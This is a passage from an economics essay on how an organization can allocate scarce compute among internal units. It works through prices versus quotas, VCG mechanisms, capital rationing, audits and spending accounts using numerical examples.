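The centre can let units trade their quotas, which combines a quota's control over the total with a price's flexibility. Auctioning a fixed supply does the same if every unit bids what the chips are worth to it. For example, suppose two units like the one above share a fixed supply of 4 blocks.

| Needs of A and B | Clearing price | A receives | B receives |
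|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| High, high | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Low, low | 14 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the extra block is worth 17 credits to A and would have been worth 15 to B, so the organization gains 2 credits compared with fixed quotas of 2 blocks each. In the second row, the units would have asked for 6 blocks at a fixed price of 16, but the auction raises the price until they want only 4.

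Weitzman recommended resalable ration tickets over both prices and fixed quotas when supply is fixed and the centre knows how much there is. If the centre can vary the supply, it still has to decide whether to fix the total or the price, and that decision depends on the same comparison of *b* and *c*.

Trading can do harm if the chips are not interchangeable. Suppose A and B use separate clusters, each with a marginal cost of 4 + 6*q*, and the centre lets them trade quota for one cluster against quota for the other. When A's needs are high and B's are low, A again buys one block from B. A's third block is worth 17 credits but costs 19 to supply, and B gives up a block that is worth 15 and costs 13. The trade therefore loses the organization 4 credits. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* proves that when the benefits of controlling two goods are independent, or the goods are complements,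 tradable quotas are never the best of the three instruments. A company that issues one kind of quota for all its chips therefore needs to check that the chips are substitutes.

### Quotas with a way out

For a single unit, the centre can avoid choosing between a quota and a fixed price by charging a price that rises with use. On the owned cluster, it could charge 4 + 6*q* for each further block, which equals the marginal cost. The unit would then take 2.25 blocks when its needs are high and 1.75 when they are low.

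*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a simpler hybrid for pollution. *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) explains that under this scheme the regulator issues a set number of licences, sells more at a high "escape valve" price and pays firms a lower price for licences they don't use. For compute, the centre could give the unit a quota of 2 blocks, sell it more at 17.5 credits a block and pay 14.5 for any it hands back. The unit would buy or hand back a quarter of a block and get the best amount in both cases. The result is exact only because *u* has two possible values. With more, the two prices would only approximate the rising cost.

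When several units share a cluster, the cost of giving one of them another block depends on how much the rest use. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), Weitzman derived the best charge that depends only on a unit's own use. When the value and cost of each additional block change at a steady rate, as they do here, that charge is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the unit's departure from its quota. In the ten-unit example with independent needs, a unit with *q* blocks should pay 16 + 0.6(*q* − 2) credits for the next one. If the units' needs have a correlation of 0.5, the 0.6 becomes 3.3, because when one unit wants more, the others probably do too.

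Burtraw and colleagues instead propose an auction in which supply rises with the price. When bids are high, a computing centre could increase supply by renting outside chips or postponing its own low-priority work. The table below gives each rule's expected gain per unit over ten fixed quotas, assuming units bid honestly.

| Correlation between units' needs | Fixed price | Price plus penalty | Auction of a fixed supply | Auction with a rising supply |
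|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

When units' needs differ, most of the gain comes from moving chips between them, which an auction of a fixed supply does well. If every unit needs more at once, only a larger supply helps. Burtraw and colleagues tested their auction, in which supply rises with the price, in laboratory experiments and in simulations of the American electricity sector. In the experiments, the rising supply made prices less volatile.

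### Revising the rule

The choice between a quota and a price matters only while the centre can't revise it. If the centre could change prices every minute and units could respond at once, Weitzman's formula would no longer apply. Some batch jobs can adjust almost that quickly, but large training runs can't. In his 1978 paper, Weitzman added that firms have little reason to take a rule seriously if they expect it to change soon.

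A centre could also let units save quota for later or borrow against future quota. But nobody can use January's idle chip-hours in February, so two months are rather like two separate clusters. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) models a regulator that sets its rule once for two periods, while firms know both periods' costs from the start. In this model, the better of a fixed price and a fixed quota always beats a quota that firms can move between periods.

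In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest (2016) reached a result more favourable to quotas by letting the regulator revise the quota between periods. When firms can save quota, its price today depends on what they expect it to be worth later. The regulator can use this to reach the best outcome in every period by choosing later quotas accordingly. But they also find that fixed prices can be better if the revisions partly reflect politics. A computing centre would also have to prevent units from using all their saved quota in the same month.

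### When the centre knows very little

All these calculations require the centre to know the slopes and how much needs vary. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows less. It knows how strongly people want a good and how much harm its use causes on average, but not whose use causes the harm. A computing centre is in this position if some jobs congest the shared network and it can't tell which. The regulator may choose any price schedule, including one that rises with use, and judges each by its worst possible outcome. For a harmful good, Kang finds that the best choice is a ceiling on how much each person may use, because a charge might mainly deter harmless users while harmful use continues.

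A uniform charge, rather than a quota, can be best if the regulator knows whether the keenest users do more or less harm than others. A centre with years of network logs may well know this. Worst-case reasoning also doesn't always favour quotas. *Robust Procurement* (2025) finds that price and quantity regulation offer the same worst-case guarantee to a regulator unsure of demand.

### What units say beforehand

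Weitzman's result is about uncertainty, and choosing the better rule doesn't stop units from lying before the centre sets the quota or price. The centre has to learn *a*, and it may well ask the unit. Suppose the unit on the owned cluster has a true *a* of 20 but claims 24. Under a quota, its allocation rises from 2 blocks to 2.5, which leaves the organization 1 credit worse off overall.

Under a price, the same claim would raise the charge from 16 credits to 19, so the unit gains by understating its needs. If it claims an *a* of 16, the centre sets a price of 13, and the unit buys an average of 3.5 blocks. This costs the organization 9 credits. On the cloud, the supplier's charges largely determine the price, so the same understatement would lower it only from 16 to 15.2 and cost the organization 0.2 credits.

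Weitzman pointed out that units can't easily hide the facts once a rule is in force, provided the centre monitors what they do. A unit that claimed an *a* of 16 should buy about 1.5 blocks at a price of 13, so a few months of buying 3.5 would show that the claim was false. But if the unit expects the centre to use its purchases to set the next price, it has a reason to buy less now than it wants.

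## Can payments make it optimal for a unit to tell the truth?

Units have an incentive to lie when the centre uses their reports to set quotas or prices, because the rest of the organization bears the resulting loss. The centre can remove this incentive by charging each unit for the loss its report causes the others. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed payments of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s.

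In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered a company whose divisions affect one another only through headquarters' decisions. Units that share a cluster fit this description as long as one unit's work doesn't feed into another's. In the simplest version of his mechanism, each unit reports how much profit it would make with each possible number of chips, and headquarters chooses the allocation with the highest reported total. It then scores each unit on its own actual profit, plus the profits the others reported for the chips they received, minus a term that depends only on the others' reports.

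Unit A can't raise its score by lying. For any allocation, let *v* be A's true profit, *r* the profit it reports and *R* the total that the other units report. The centre chooses the allocation that maximizes *r* + *R*. A wants the one that maximizes *v* + *R*, because it can't influence the last term of its score. If A is honest, *r* equals *v*, so the centre maximizes *v* + *R*, as A wants. A lie can only lead the centre to an allocation where *v* + *R* is the same or lower.

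The argument uses the other units' reports but not their true profits, so it holds even if they all lie. Groves had shown only that honesty is best for a manager when the others are honest too. *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) showed that the mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is best for each manager whatever the others report.

### Two blocks of chips and three units

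The centre usually sets the last term of the score to the highest total the other units could have reached if this unit had wanted nothing. The unit then pays the difference between that total and what the others now get, which is the harm it does them. This version is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism. The centre doesn't have to measure what a unit's chips turned out to be worth, because the unit keeps that value and the centre only collects the payment.

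Suppose the centre has two equal blocks of chips. Units A, B and C each want one block and value it at 9, 6 and 4 credits respectively. The centre gives the blocks to A and B. If A were absent, B and C would each get a block, worth 6 + 4 = 10 credits in total. With A present, they get only B's 6, so A pays the difference of 4. If B were absent, A and C would get 9 + 4 = 13 credits of value. With B present, they get only A's 9, so B also pays 4.

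| Reports by A, B and C | Winners | Each winner pays | Gain to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 4 (all honest) | A and B | 4 | 5, 2, 0 |
| 20, 6, 4 (A overstates) | A and B | 4 | 5, 2, 0 |
| 3, 6, 4 (A understates) | B and C | 3 | 0, 3, 1 |
| 9, 6, 7 (C overstates) | A and C | 6 | 3, 0, −2 |

In the last row, C takes a block that B reported to be worth 6, so C pays 6 for something it values at 4 and loses 2. A gains nothing by exaggerating because its report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If winners paid their own bids instead, A would do best to guess C's value and report slightly more.

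VCG also removes a large unit's incentive to lower the price by asking for fewer chips than it wants. When A and B shared 100 chips at a clearing price, A could gain about 14 credits this way. If A reports honestly under VCG, it receives the same 46.7 chips as it would by reporting honestly at a clearing price, pays 194 credits, equal to the value B loses, and has a net benefit of 163. If it understates its demand as before, its net benefit falls to 153, and this 10-credit loss equals the organization's loss.

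### Sharing the profits instead

Profit sharing, which pays each manager a salary plus a fixed share of the whole organization's profit, needs much less calculation. If the other units report honestly, an honest report leads the centre to the most profitable allocation, which also pays the manager the most.

But honesty is no longer best if the others lie. Suppose B adds 1 credit to the value it reports for every chip. If A stays honest, it receives 40 chips instead of 46.7 and the organization loses 3.3 credits of value. If A also adds 1 credit per chip, the two exaggerations cancel and the allocation is right again. A manager who shares the profits therefore wants to exaggerate exactly as much as the other manager does and has to guess how much that is, whereas under VCG honesty is best whatever the other manager reports.

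Groves also noted that under profit sharing, one manager's bad decision reduces everyone's share. His scheme uses the other units' reported profits, so A's score doesn't fall if B wastes its chips afterwards.

*Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) compared the two schemes in a laboratory with 198 students and employees of a German university. Pairs of participants played division managers for ten rounds. Each round, they privately learned how productive their divisions were, reported a figure and received part of a shared resource. Some pairs could chat anonymously before reporting. In one version, each participant also had a 10% chance of an audit, and lost the round's earnings if the audit exposed a false report.

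| Scheme | Truthful reports | Headquarters' average loss per pair and round |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44% | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 22% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 49% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73% | 0.63 |

The loss is the difference between what headquarters earned after paying the managers and what it would have earned if everyone had been honest. Chatting helped the managers coordinate on an efficient allocation under profit sharing, but it helped them collude under the Groves scheme. Without chat, losses under the two schemes did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

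The experiment tested a version that subtracts nothing from the score, so each manager earned more when the other overstated, at headquarters' expense. With the VCG term, an overstatement by one manager would raise what the other has to pay, so the collusion result doesn't carry over directly. Participants' confusion might carry over, since even without chat only 63% of those under the Groves scheme could say afterwards that honesty had been in their own interest. Arnold and colleagues also report that companies do not use the mechanism to pay managers.

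### When managers also have to work

The discussion so far assumes that managers care only about the profit in their scores. In *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, Cohen and Loeb (1984) considered managers who also dislike effort. Under profit sharing, honest reporting is then generally no longer an equilibrium. A manager may misreport to change her division's allocation and then work less.

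For example, suppose a manager receives 10% of the organization's profit. Her project would earn 100 credits but take effort that she values at 12 credits. The same chips would earn 60 credits elsewhere with no effort from her. If she gets the chips, her share is 10 credits, which leaves her 2 worse off after her effort. If she understates her project's value so that the chips go elsewhere, she receives 6 credits. A Groves score that credited her with the full 100 and charged her 60 would leave her 28 credits better off after her effort, so she would want the chips.

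Cohen and Loeb found that a reinterpreted Groves scheme is still strategy-proof in a model without chance events where headquarters maximizes profit before paying its managers. The last condition matters because letting a manager keep every extra credit of profit is expensive. Groves suggested that the centre could charge each unit a fixed fee, like the price of a franchise, which would recover the money if managers could afford it.

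Friebel and Raith (2006), in *Resource Allocation and Firm Scope*, studied a company that can base pay only on results, not on what managers report. Its managers must put in effort to come up with good projects. A bonus on their own division's profit encourages that effort, but it also encourages a manager with a bad project to call it good, because even a bad project earns more with more resources.

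In an example that fits the model, two divisions with one project each share two blocks of a resource. A bad project earns 1.2 credits with one block and 1.8 with two, and a good project earns three times as much. Half of all projects are good. The company gives both blocks to a good project if the other is bad, and otherwise gives one block to each.

| What a manager with a bad project reports | Own division's expected profit | Other division's expected profit |
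|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| "Good" | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The lie gains his division 0.9 credits and loses the other 1.5, so he will be honest only if his bonus rate on the other division's profit is at least 60% of the rate on his own. But that second bonus weakens his reason to work, because he collects it even when his own project is bad. To keep both managers honest and working, the company must pay 36% more in bonuses than if each division kept its own block. The better allocation raises profit by only about 6%, so it is worth having only if bonuses are small compared with profit.

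Friebel and Raith find that the company is sometimes better off running the divisions separately or paying flat salaries. A flat salary removes a manager's reason to lie, but also his reason to work harder. The extra cost also disappears if a contract can reward a manager for admitting that his project is bad. If fewer than a quarter of projects in this example were good, a large bonus for success in both divisions at once would also eliminate the extra cost.

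### Where the money goes

VCG payments generally leave the centre with a surplus, which is 8 credits in the two-block example. If the centre returned this surplus in equal shares, C could gain by claiming 5 instead of 4, because A and B would then pay 5 each and C's refund would rise from 2.67 credits to 3.33.

Holmstrom (1979) proved that, for a broad class of possible preferences, only Groves's scheme both picks the best allocation and is strategy-proof. To keep both properties, the centre can change only the part of a unit's payment that the unit can't influence.

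This still allows partial refunds. Suppose a fourth unit, D, also wants a block and values it at 3 credits. The centre could refund each unit a quarter of what it would have collected without that unit. A, B and C would receive 1.5 credits each and D would receive 2, so the centre would return 6.5 of its 8 credits. No unit could influence its own refund.

The surplus is a smaller problem inside an organization than among strangers, because the centre can spend it on everyone's behalf. Groves pointed out that if the scores are used only to measure success, they needn't add up to any fixed share of profit.

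### Finding the best allocation

Finding the best allocation is easy when each unit wants one identical block, but much harder when jobs need bundles of chips, memory and network capacity and are useless without all of them. Thirty such jobs can be combined in more than a billion ways. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) notes that the problem is *NP-hard* in many constrained settings, meaning nobody knows a method that always stays fast as the number of jobs grows. To calculate the payments, the centre also has to solve the problem again for every unit, so *N* units require *N* + 1 solutions, as *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) points out.

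The centre could settle for a good allocation rather than the best one, but *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) warns that VCG payments then no longer guarantee that telling the truth is optimal. *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a common shortcut for supercomputer networks, which is to serve the bids with the highest value per unit of the resource first. Suppose one unit's job needs one of two blocks and is worth 5 credits, while another unit's job needs both and is worth 8. The small job wins because 5 credits per block is more than 4. Its owner must then pay 8 credits, the value the other unit lost, for a job worth 5. If the owner had claimed the job was worth only 3 credits, it would have got no block and paid nothing, which is better than losing 3 credits.

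A better approach is to limit the allocations in advance to a smaller set and find the best one in that set exactly. The proof still holds because it doesn't require the set to include every possible allocation. *Boost+* (2026) proves this for an auction that selects blocks of transactions.

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to requests for a language model. Requests that begin with the same text take less computation when processed one after another, because the server can reuse its work on the shared part. The auction therefore keeps such requests together, and bids determine only the order of the groups and the order within them. The group with the highest average bid goes first.

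Suppose two requests share an opening and have bids of 9 and 1 credits, while a third has a bid of 6. The group's average bid is 5, so the third request goes first and the request with the bid of 9 goes second. If second place is worth half as much as first and last place is worth nothing, the total value is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 credits. Ordering the requests by their individual bids would have given 12. Without the third bid, the other two users would have had 9.5 credits of value instead of 4.5, so the third user pays the difference of 5 credits.

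Harris and colleagues also found a way to calculate all the payments together in little more time than it takes to sort the requests. In their tests, the auction achieved about 80% of the value of serving requests strictly by bid, but strict bid order made the average wait up to 12 times as long. Compared with an equally efficient order that ignored bids, the auction raised total value by 12–18.6% when users' values were independent, and by up to 100% when they weren't.

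### Different prices for the same chips

VCG can charge two units different amounts for identical chips. In the earlier example, A, B and C value a block at 9, 6 and 4, and there are two blocks. If a fourth unit needs both blocks and values the pair at 12, A and B still win, but A now pays 6 and B pays 4. This is because without A, the centre would have given both blocks to the new unit, whereas without B, it would have given B's block to C. A's manager may well find this explanation unsatisfying, particularly if she isn't allowed to see the other units' reports.

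Groves recognized that his scheme in effect charges each unit a different price, and that even the price formula can differ between units. The price differences shrink as the number of units grows. With two units sharing 100 chips, A pays an average of 4.17 credits a chip and B pays 2.67. With ten units of each kind and 1,000 chips, the averages are 5.25 and 5.24, close to the clearing price of 5.33. An organization with many small teams could therefore charge everyone the clearing price and lose little.

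Units also have to report less under a single price. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) explains that when the centre can divide a resource freely, VCG requires each unit to report how much it values every amount it might receive. A team that struggles to estimate what 512 chips are worth to it may have no idea what 300 are worth.

### The payment has to cost the unit something

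The proof assumes that a unit judges an outcome by the value of its chips minus the payment, both measured in credits. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. This is the most important condition for allocation inside an organization. Companies bidding with their own money come close to meeting it, but a department spending an internal budget may not.

Suppose A, B and C each have 10 credits that buy only these blocks and expire at the end of the month. C now loses nothing by paying 6 credits for a block it values at 4, so it reports a value of 10. A and B do the same, so the centre has to draw lots, and the blocks produce 12.7 credits of value on average instead of 15. In the proof's terms, each unit wants to maximize *v* alone, while the centre maximizes *r* + *R*, so an honest report no longer gets the unit what it wants.

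Less extreme cases also cause errors. If C values a saved credit at only half a credit, it will claim 8 for its block and outbid B. It pays 6 credits, which are worth 3 to it, and gains 1 while the organization loses 2. The harm arises because units value leftover credits differently. If all three valued them at half, they would claim 18, 12 and 8, and the blocks would still go to A and B.

As with chargeback, the person who writes the request has to care about the payment. Groves and Loeb assume that managers maximize the measure headquarters uses to evaluate them. Groves acknowledges that a larger stake might motivate managers more, but follows the usual assumption in economics that people will act to gain even a penny.

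The centre can make leftover credits valuable by letting units spend them on staff or equipment, or save them for later auctions. But if units can save credits, honest bidding may no longer be optimal. Suppose a unit has 6 credits to last through January and February, and a block costs 6 credits each month. A block is worth 9 credits to the unit in January and 15 in February. If the unit bids honestly in January, it wins a block and can't afford the more valuable one in February. It does better to bid less than 6 in January and keep its credits.

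Harris and colleagues designed an automatic bidder for this problem. It multiplies all of a user's values by the same factor and adjusts the factor after each auction, based on how fast the user is spending the budget. Its average loss per auction, compared with the best bidding policy in hindsight, shrinks as the number of auctions grows. They also show that scaled bids reduce total value only when users' factors differ enough to change the order of requests. A unit with a large budget and little to do will scale its bids down less than a unit with a small budget, and may win chips that the other needed more.

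## Why might a centre refuse projects that are worth funding?

Payments make units honest only if the units have money they would mind losing, and many departments don't. To encourage honesty, the centre can instead refuse expensive projects, including some that are worth more than they cost. Economists call this *capital rationing* when companies do it with investment money. It differs from proportional rationing, in which every unit gets part of its request, because some units get nothing.

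*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) showed why a company might deliberately ration capital, underfunding a task even though more money would bring in more than it costs. If division managers know more than headquarters, the best budgeting policy can involve both rationing and its opposite, slack.

### Refusing the larger claim

Suppose a unit proposes an experiment that is worth as much to the organization as 10,000 GPU-hours of other work. The experiment takes either 6,000 or 9,000 GPU-hours with equal probability, and only the unit knows which. It is worth running either way.

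If the centre grants any claim up to 9,000, the unit always claims 9,000. When it needs only 6,000, it can use the other 3,000 for side projects or skip the work of making its code efficient. If the centre refuses every claim above 6,000, it never grants more than the unit needs, but it loses the experiment in the half of cases where the experiment needs 9,000.

| Rule | Gain if the experiment takes 6,000 hours | Gain if it takes 9,000 | Average gain |
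|---|---|---|---|
| Grant any claim up to 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuse claims above 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Centre knows the true figure | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

If the lower figure has probability *p*, refusing larger claims gains 4,000*p* on average, which exceeds 1,000 when *p* is above one quarter.

Approving only some of the larger claims doesn't help. Suppose the centre approves a fraction *q* of them and the unit cares only about spare hours. A unit that needs 6,000 hours can expect 3,000*q* spare hours from lying, so the centre has to give it that many spare hours for telling the truth. The average gain is 4,000*p* + 1,000*q*(1 − 4*p*), which decreases with *q* if *p* is above one quarter and increases with *q* if *p* is below one quarter. The centre should therefore approve all the larger claims or none.

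When there are more than two possible amounts of compute an experiment could need, the best ceiling often leaves some units with spare hours as well. If the experiment is equally likely to take 5,000, 6,000 or 9,000 hours, the centre does best with a ceiling of 6,000. A unit that needs 5,000 keeps 1,000 spare hours, and a unit that needs 9,000 gets nothing.

These results assume that spare hours are worth nothing to the organization. In the example with two costs, granting 9,000 hours becomes the better rule if side projects yield more than two thirds of what the same hours would yield elsewhere. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) points out that slack can motivate managers. A researcher who may keep the hours she saves has a reason to look for a design that needs fewer of them. *Project Evaluation and Control in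 Decentralized Firms* (Paik and Sen, 1995) likewise found that rationing need not be the only rational outcome when a project depends on the manager's effort as well as capital.

### Hurdle rates

A *hurdle rate* is the minimum expected return a project needs to be funded. A ceiling of 6,000 hours requires the experiment to yield at least 1.67 hours' worth of value for each hour it uses. If it needs 9,000 hours, it yields only 1.11, so the centre refuses it even though it is worth more than the hours it uses.

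With money, a project breaks even when its return equals the company's cost of capital, which is what the company must pay its lenders and shareholders. Suppose a project costs 9 credits and brings in 11 a year later, a return of 22%. A company with a 10% cost of capital would gain from the project, but would refuse it if the company's hurdle rate, the minimum return it requires, were 25%. In Antle and Eppen's model, the best hurdle rate is always above the cost of capital.

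The example assumes the centre knows what the experiment is worth. If only the unit knows, it can get a 9,000-hour experiment over the hurdle by claiming the result is worth 15,000 hours. A ceiling on hours is harder to evade, because the centre can meter hours but not value.

The centre must also keep to its rule even when an exception would benefit the organization. If a unit claims 9,000 hours under a ceiling of 6,000, the centre can infer that the claim is true and that approving it would gain the organization 1,000 hours. But if the centre relents, units that need 6,000 will learn to claim 9,000. Suppose a unit values approval as much as 3,000 spare hours. An honest claim of 6,000 then brings it a benefit of 3,000, while a false claim of 9,000 brings 6,000 if the centre relents and nothing if it refuses. The unit therefore does better on average by lying if the centre relents more than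 half the time.

A fixed budget makes it harder to relent. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* (1997) compares it with a high hurdle rate as a way to stop managers shirking. Either rule needs something to stop the company from investing more afterwards. With a fixed budget, that obstacle is the cost of raising more capital. Similarly, an organization whose cluster is full can't easily relent, but one that can rent more chips the same afternoon has to rely on its executives to keep refusing.

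### Managers who always want more

So far the unit has wanted spare hours for a project of fixed size. Harris and Raviv (1996) considered a single project whose size can vary, run by a manager who always benefits from having more capital. Only the manager knows how productive capital would be in the project, unless headquarters pays for an audit. The best procedure is to set a spending limit that the manager can ask to exceed, at the risk of an audit. The most productive projects may then get too little capital, and the least productive too much.

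Suppose a project deserves 20, 40 or 100 chips with equal probability. If it gets the wrong number, the organization loses 0.05 credits times the square of the error. An audit costs 30 credits and always reveals the right number. The manager takes as many chips as she can.

| Rule | Average loss from errors | Average cost of audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 53 chips, no audits | 57.8 | 0 | 57.8 |
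| 30 chips freely, audit requests for 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 20 chips freely, audit anything larger | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Audit every project | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Under the best of these rules, a project that deserves 20 chips and one that deserves 40 both get 30. The second project's manager would welcome an audit, but the centre would spend 30 credits to correct an error that costs 5. It should therefore announce that it will consider only projects that deserve at least 55 chips, and give nothing to a manager whose project turns out to deserve fewer.

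The centre can audit 70% of large requests at random instead of all of them. A false request for 100 chips then gets the manager 30 on average, which is no more than the manager could have taken freely. The average cost of audits falls from 10 credits to 7.

*Capital budgeting and delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) found that expensive audits are a reason to let managers decide more for themselves. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) gives an example of the opposite case, a textile plant in India where the manager needed his superior's approval for even very minor spending. The superior lived next to the plant, so checking probably took him little effort.

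Most managers want more than they should have, but not an unlimited amount. Halac and Yared (2016) show in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* that if audits are cheap enough, the centre should still give such managers a free allowance and audit requests above it. If audits cost more, the centre may do better to audit medium-sized requests and let the largest through unchecked. A team that wants 300 chips could then try to avoid the audit by asking for more, so the centre would have to make the unaudited allocation so large, say 1,000 chips, that the team wouldn't want it. Few centres could keep to such a wasteful rule. Halac and Yared find that a centre that can't commit to inefficient allocations should audit only above a threshold, if at all.

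### An account that fills up over time

Units propose projects all year, so the centre can also discourage a unit from making large requests by giving it less later. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) models a manager who receives projects at random times and gets a private benefit from every dollar she spends. Only she knows when a project arrives and how good it is, unless headquarters pays for an audit. In the basic model, headquarters never observes how projects turn out, so it can't base her pay on results.

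The best arrangement is a spending account that the centre tops up over time, with a threshold above which projects need the centre's approval. Suppose a unit has 10,000 GPU-hours in its account and the threshold is 4,000. It can run a 1,500-hour test without asking anyone, which leaves 8,500. If it then wants 6,000 hours for a training run, it must ask the centre, even though its account could cover the run. If an audit confirms that the run deserves more than 4,000 hours, the centre supplies all the hours for the run and the balance stays at 8,500.

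The unit has no reason to pad the small test, because it would use up its own hours. It also gains nothing by splitting the training run into small jobs to avoid the audit, since together these would take 6,000 hours from its account. The threshold exists because an audit costs the same for a project of any size, while a larger withdrawal holds back more of the unit's future work.

In the model, a manager caught making a false claim never receives anything again. Few real centres would go that far. Malenko notes in his 2011 paper that milder punishments make audits less effective but don't change the form of the best arrangement.

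The account has to grow fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the manager values an hour next month 5% less than an hour today, 1,000 unspent hours should grow to about 1,050. She then gains nothing by rushing into a large project and can save her hours for a better one. Like saved quota, the balance is only a claim on future capacity, so the centre should lend the idle chips to others in the meantime.

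Letting hours expire would encourage a different kind of waste, because a unit with hours left in December would lose nothing by using them on work of little value. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, finds that an organization should let units carry over some of their unused funds, though not necessarily all, and in most cases should audit only large spending.

Under Malenko's arrangement, units still invest the wrong amount. A unit has little left for the next good project if it has just run several others, and it spends too freely when its account is full. A project funded from the unit's account also gets less than an equally good one that the centre funds after an audit.

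The result assumes that every dollar spent gives the manager the same private benefit. This assumption fails if, for example, a team enjoys training large models more than cleaning data. The centre might then need a separate account for each kind of work. If the parties can renegotiate later, the account should be smaller from the start.

OpenAI's research leaders rank about 300 projects every one to two months. At a company like this, a compute threshold for review would let leaders focus on the largest projects. If 30 of the projects used most of the compute, the leaders could review only those and spend ten times as long on each.

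### What financial officers report

Many companies already combine thresholds with budgets that divisions can spend freely. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, sent a questionnaire in April 2010 to 992 companies with several lines of business in 11 Western European countries, and chief financial officers at 115 of them completed it. About 97% of these companies required headquarters' approval for investments above a certain size, with a median threshold of €500,000. On average, 39% of capital spending needed no such approval. The share was 32% in companies with more severe conflicts of interest between managers and headquarters, and 44% in the rest.

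The CFOs' answers also support the assumptions behind these models. About 71% agreed that division managers knew their businesses better than headquarters did, and 56% that managers preferred larger divisions with more capital. Half said that forecasts of cash flow and project value exceeded actual outcomes. Only 11% thought managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies, so managers' desire for larger divisions seems to be a bigger problem than laziness.

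When Hoang and colleagues asked CFOs how companies stop managers from overstating their projects, 53% rated hurdle rates above the true cost of capital as very or highly important. More gave that rating to pay linked to the whole company's performance (73%) and to proposals that headquarters can verify (69%), and fewer gave it to audits after the investment (44%).

The screening theory implies that high hurdle rates should be most useful where conflicts of interest are worst, but only 44% of CFOs in those companies rated them as important, compared with 62% in the others. The difference is only weakly significant. Companies with severe conflicts may prefer a blunter rule, since 41% of them limited a division's investment to the cash it generated, compared with 18% of the others. If that rule were applied to compute, a research team that earns no revenue would get none.

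The survey is limited because Hoang and colleagues could not check the anonymous answers against company accounts, and more than half of the answers came from German-speaking countries. The questions were also about capital, not compute.

*Capital Budgeting and Divisional Performance Measurement* (Johnson and Pfeiffer, 2015) cites older surveys which found that companies on average charge their divisions rates well above the cost of capital, though some charge less. A division may ignore what others lose when it takes a scarce resource, so a high rate may simply reflect the shortage, as a clearing price for chips does. High rates therefore don't prove that companies are screening out false claims.

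### Good work that is hard to document

The main objection to rationing is that the centre rejects good work. In the first example, it turns down a worthwhile experiment half the time. Audits can recover much of that loss. Suppose that checking a claim of 9,000 hours uses the equivalent of 400 hours, counting an engineer's time and a short test run. The centre approves the experiment if the claim is true and rejects it otherwise, so a unit that needs 6,000 hours has no reason to claim more. The average gain rises from 2,000 hours to 2,300, out of a possible 2,500.

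Some projects are much easier to audit than others. A team that wants to repeat a known method on a larger scale can show logs from its smaller runs, while a team with a new idea may have no evidence yet. Headquarters may also favour quick results when it knows little about the work. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, 80% of CFOs whose companies had unrelated businesses attached great importance to how soon an investment pays back its cost, compared with 52% of other CFOs. CFOs also relied heavily on their assessment of a manager's abilities, which may help a researcher with a strong record but not a newcomer.

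A spending account protects small experiments of this kind, because the unit doesn't have to justify them to anyone. For larger ones, the centre can commit compute in stages. Johnson and Pfeiffer analyse projects that compete for a scarce resource in two stages, and find that the conflict of interest between managers and the company should affect only the charge at the second stage. A centre could therefore give a new idea a modest first run on ordinary terms and apply the higher hurdle when the team has results to show and asks to scale it up.

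## Can bonuses reward honest forecasts if targets rise afterwards?

Rationing turns away good projects, and audits take up engineers' time. A centre could instead pay units for accurate forecasts, as the Soviet Union tried with its state enterprises from 1971. In theory, the scheme works well for a single year. It works less well when the centre uses what it has learned to set the next year's target or budget.

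### Why Soviet managers hid capacity

Central planners gave each enterprise an output target and a bonus for meeting it. They needed to know in advance what each enterprise would produce, because one factory's output was another's raw material. But each enterprise knew its capacity better than the planners did, and its manager wanted a low target.

Suppose an enterprise can make 100 units, and its manager receives 40 credits for meeting the target and 0.2 for each unit above it. With a target of 100, she earns 40 credits. If she persuades the planners that she can make only 80 and they set that as the target, she earns 44 by making 100. She also gains by overstating how much steel and labour she needs, since spare inputs make any target easier to meet.

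The 1971 reform let the manager choose her own target and tied the bonus to her choice. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyses how it worked. Planners first announce a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it and three rates. The manager then picks a higher or lower target, which raises or lowers the planned bonus at the first rate. At the end of the year, the other two rates adjust the bonus for output above or below her target.

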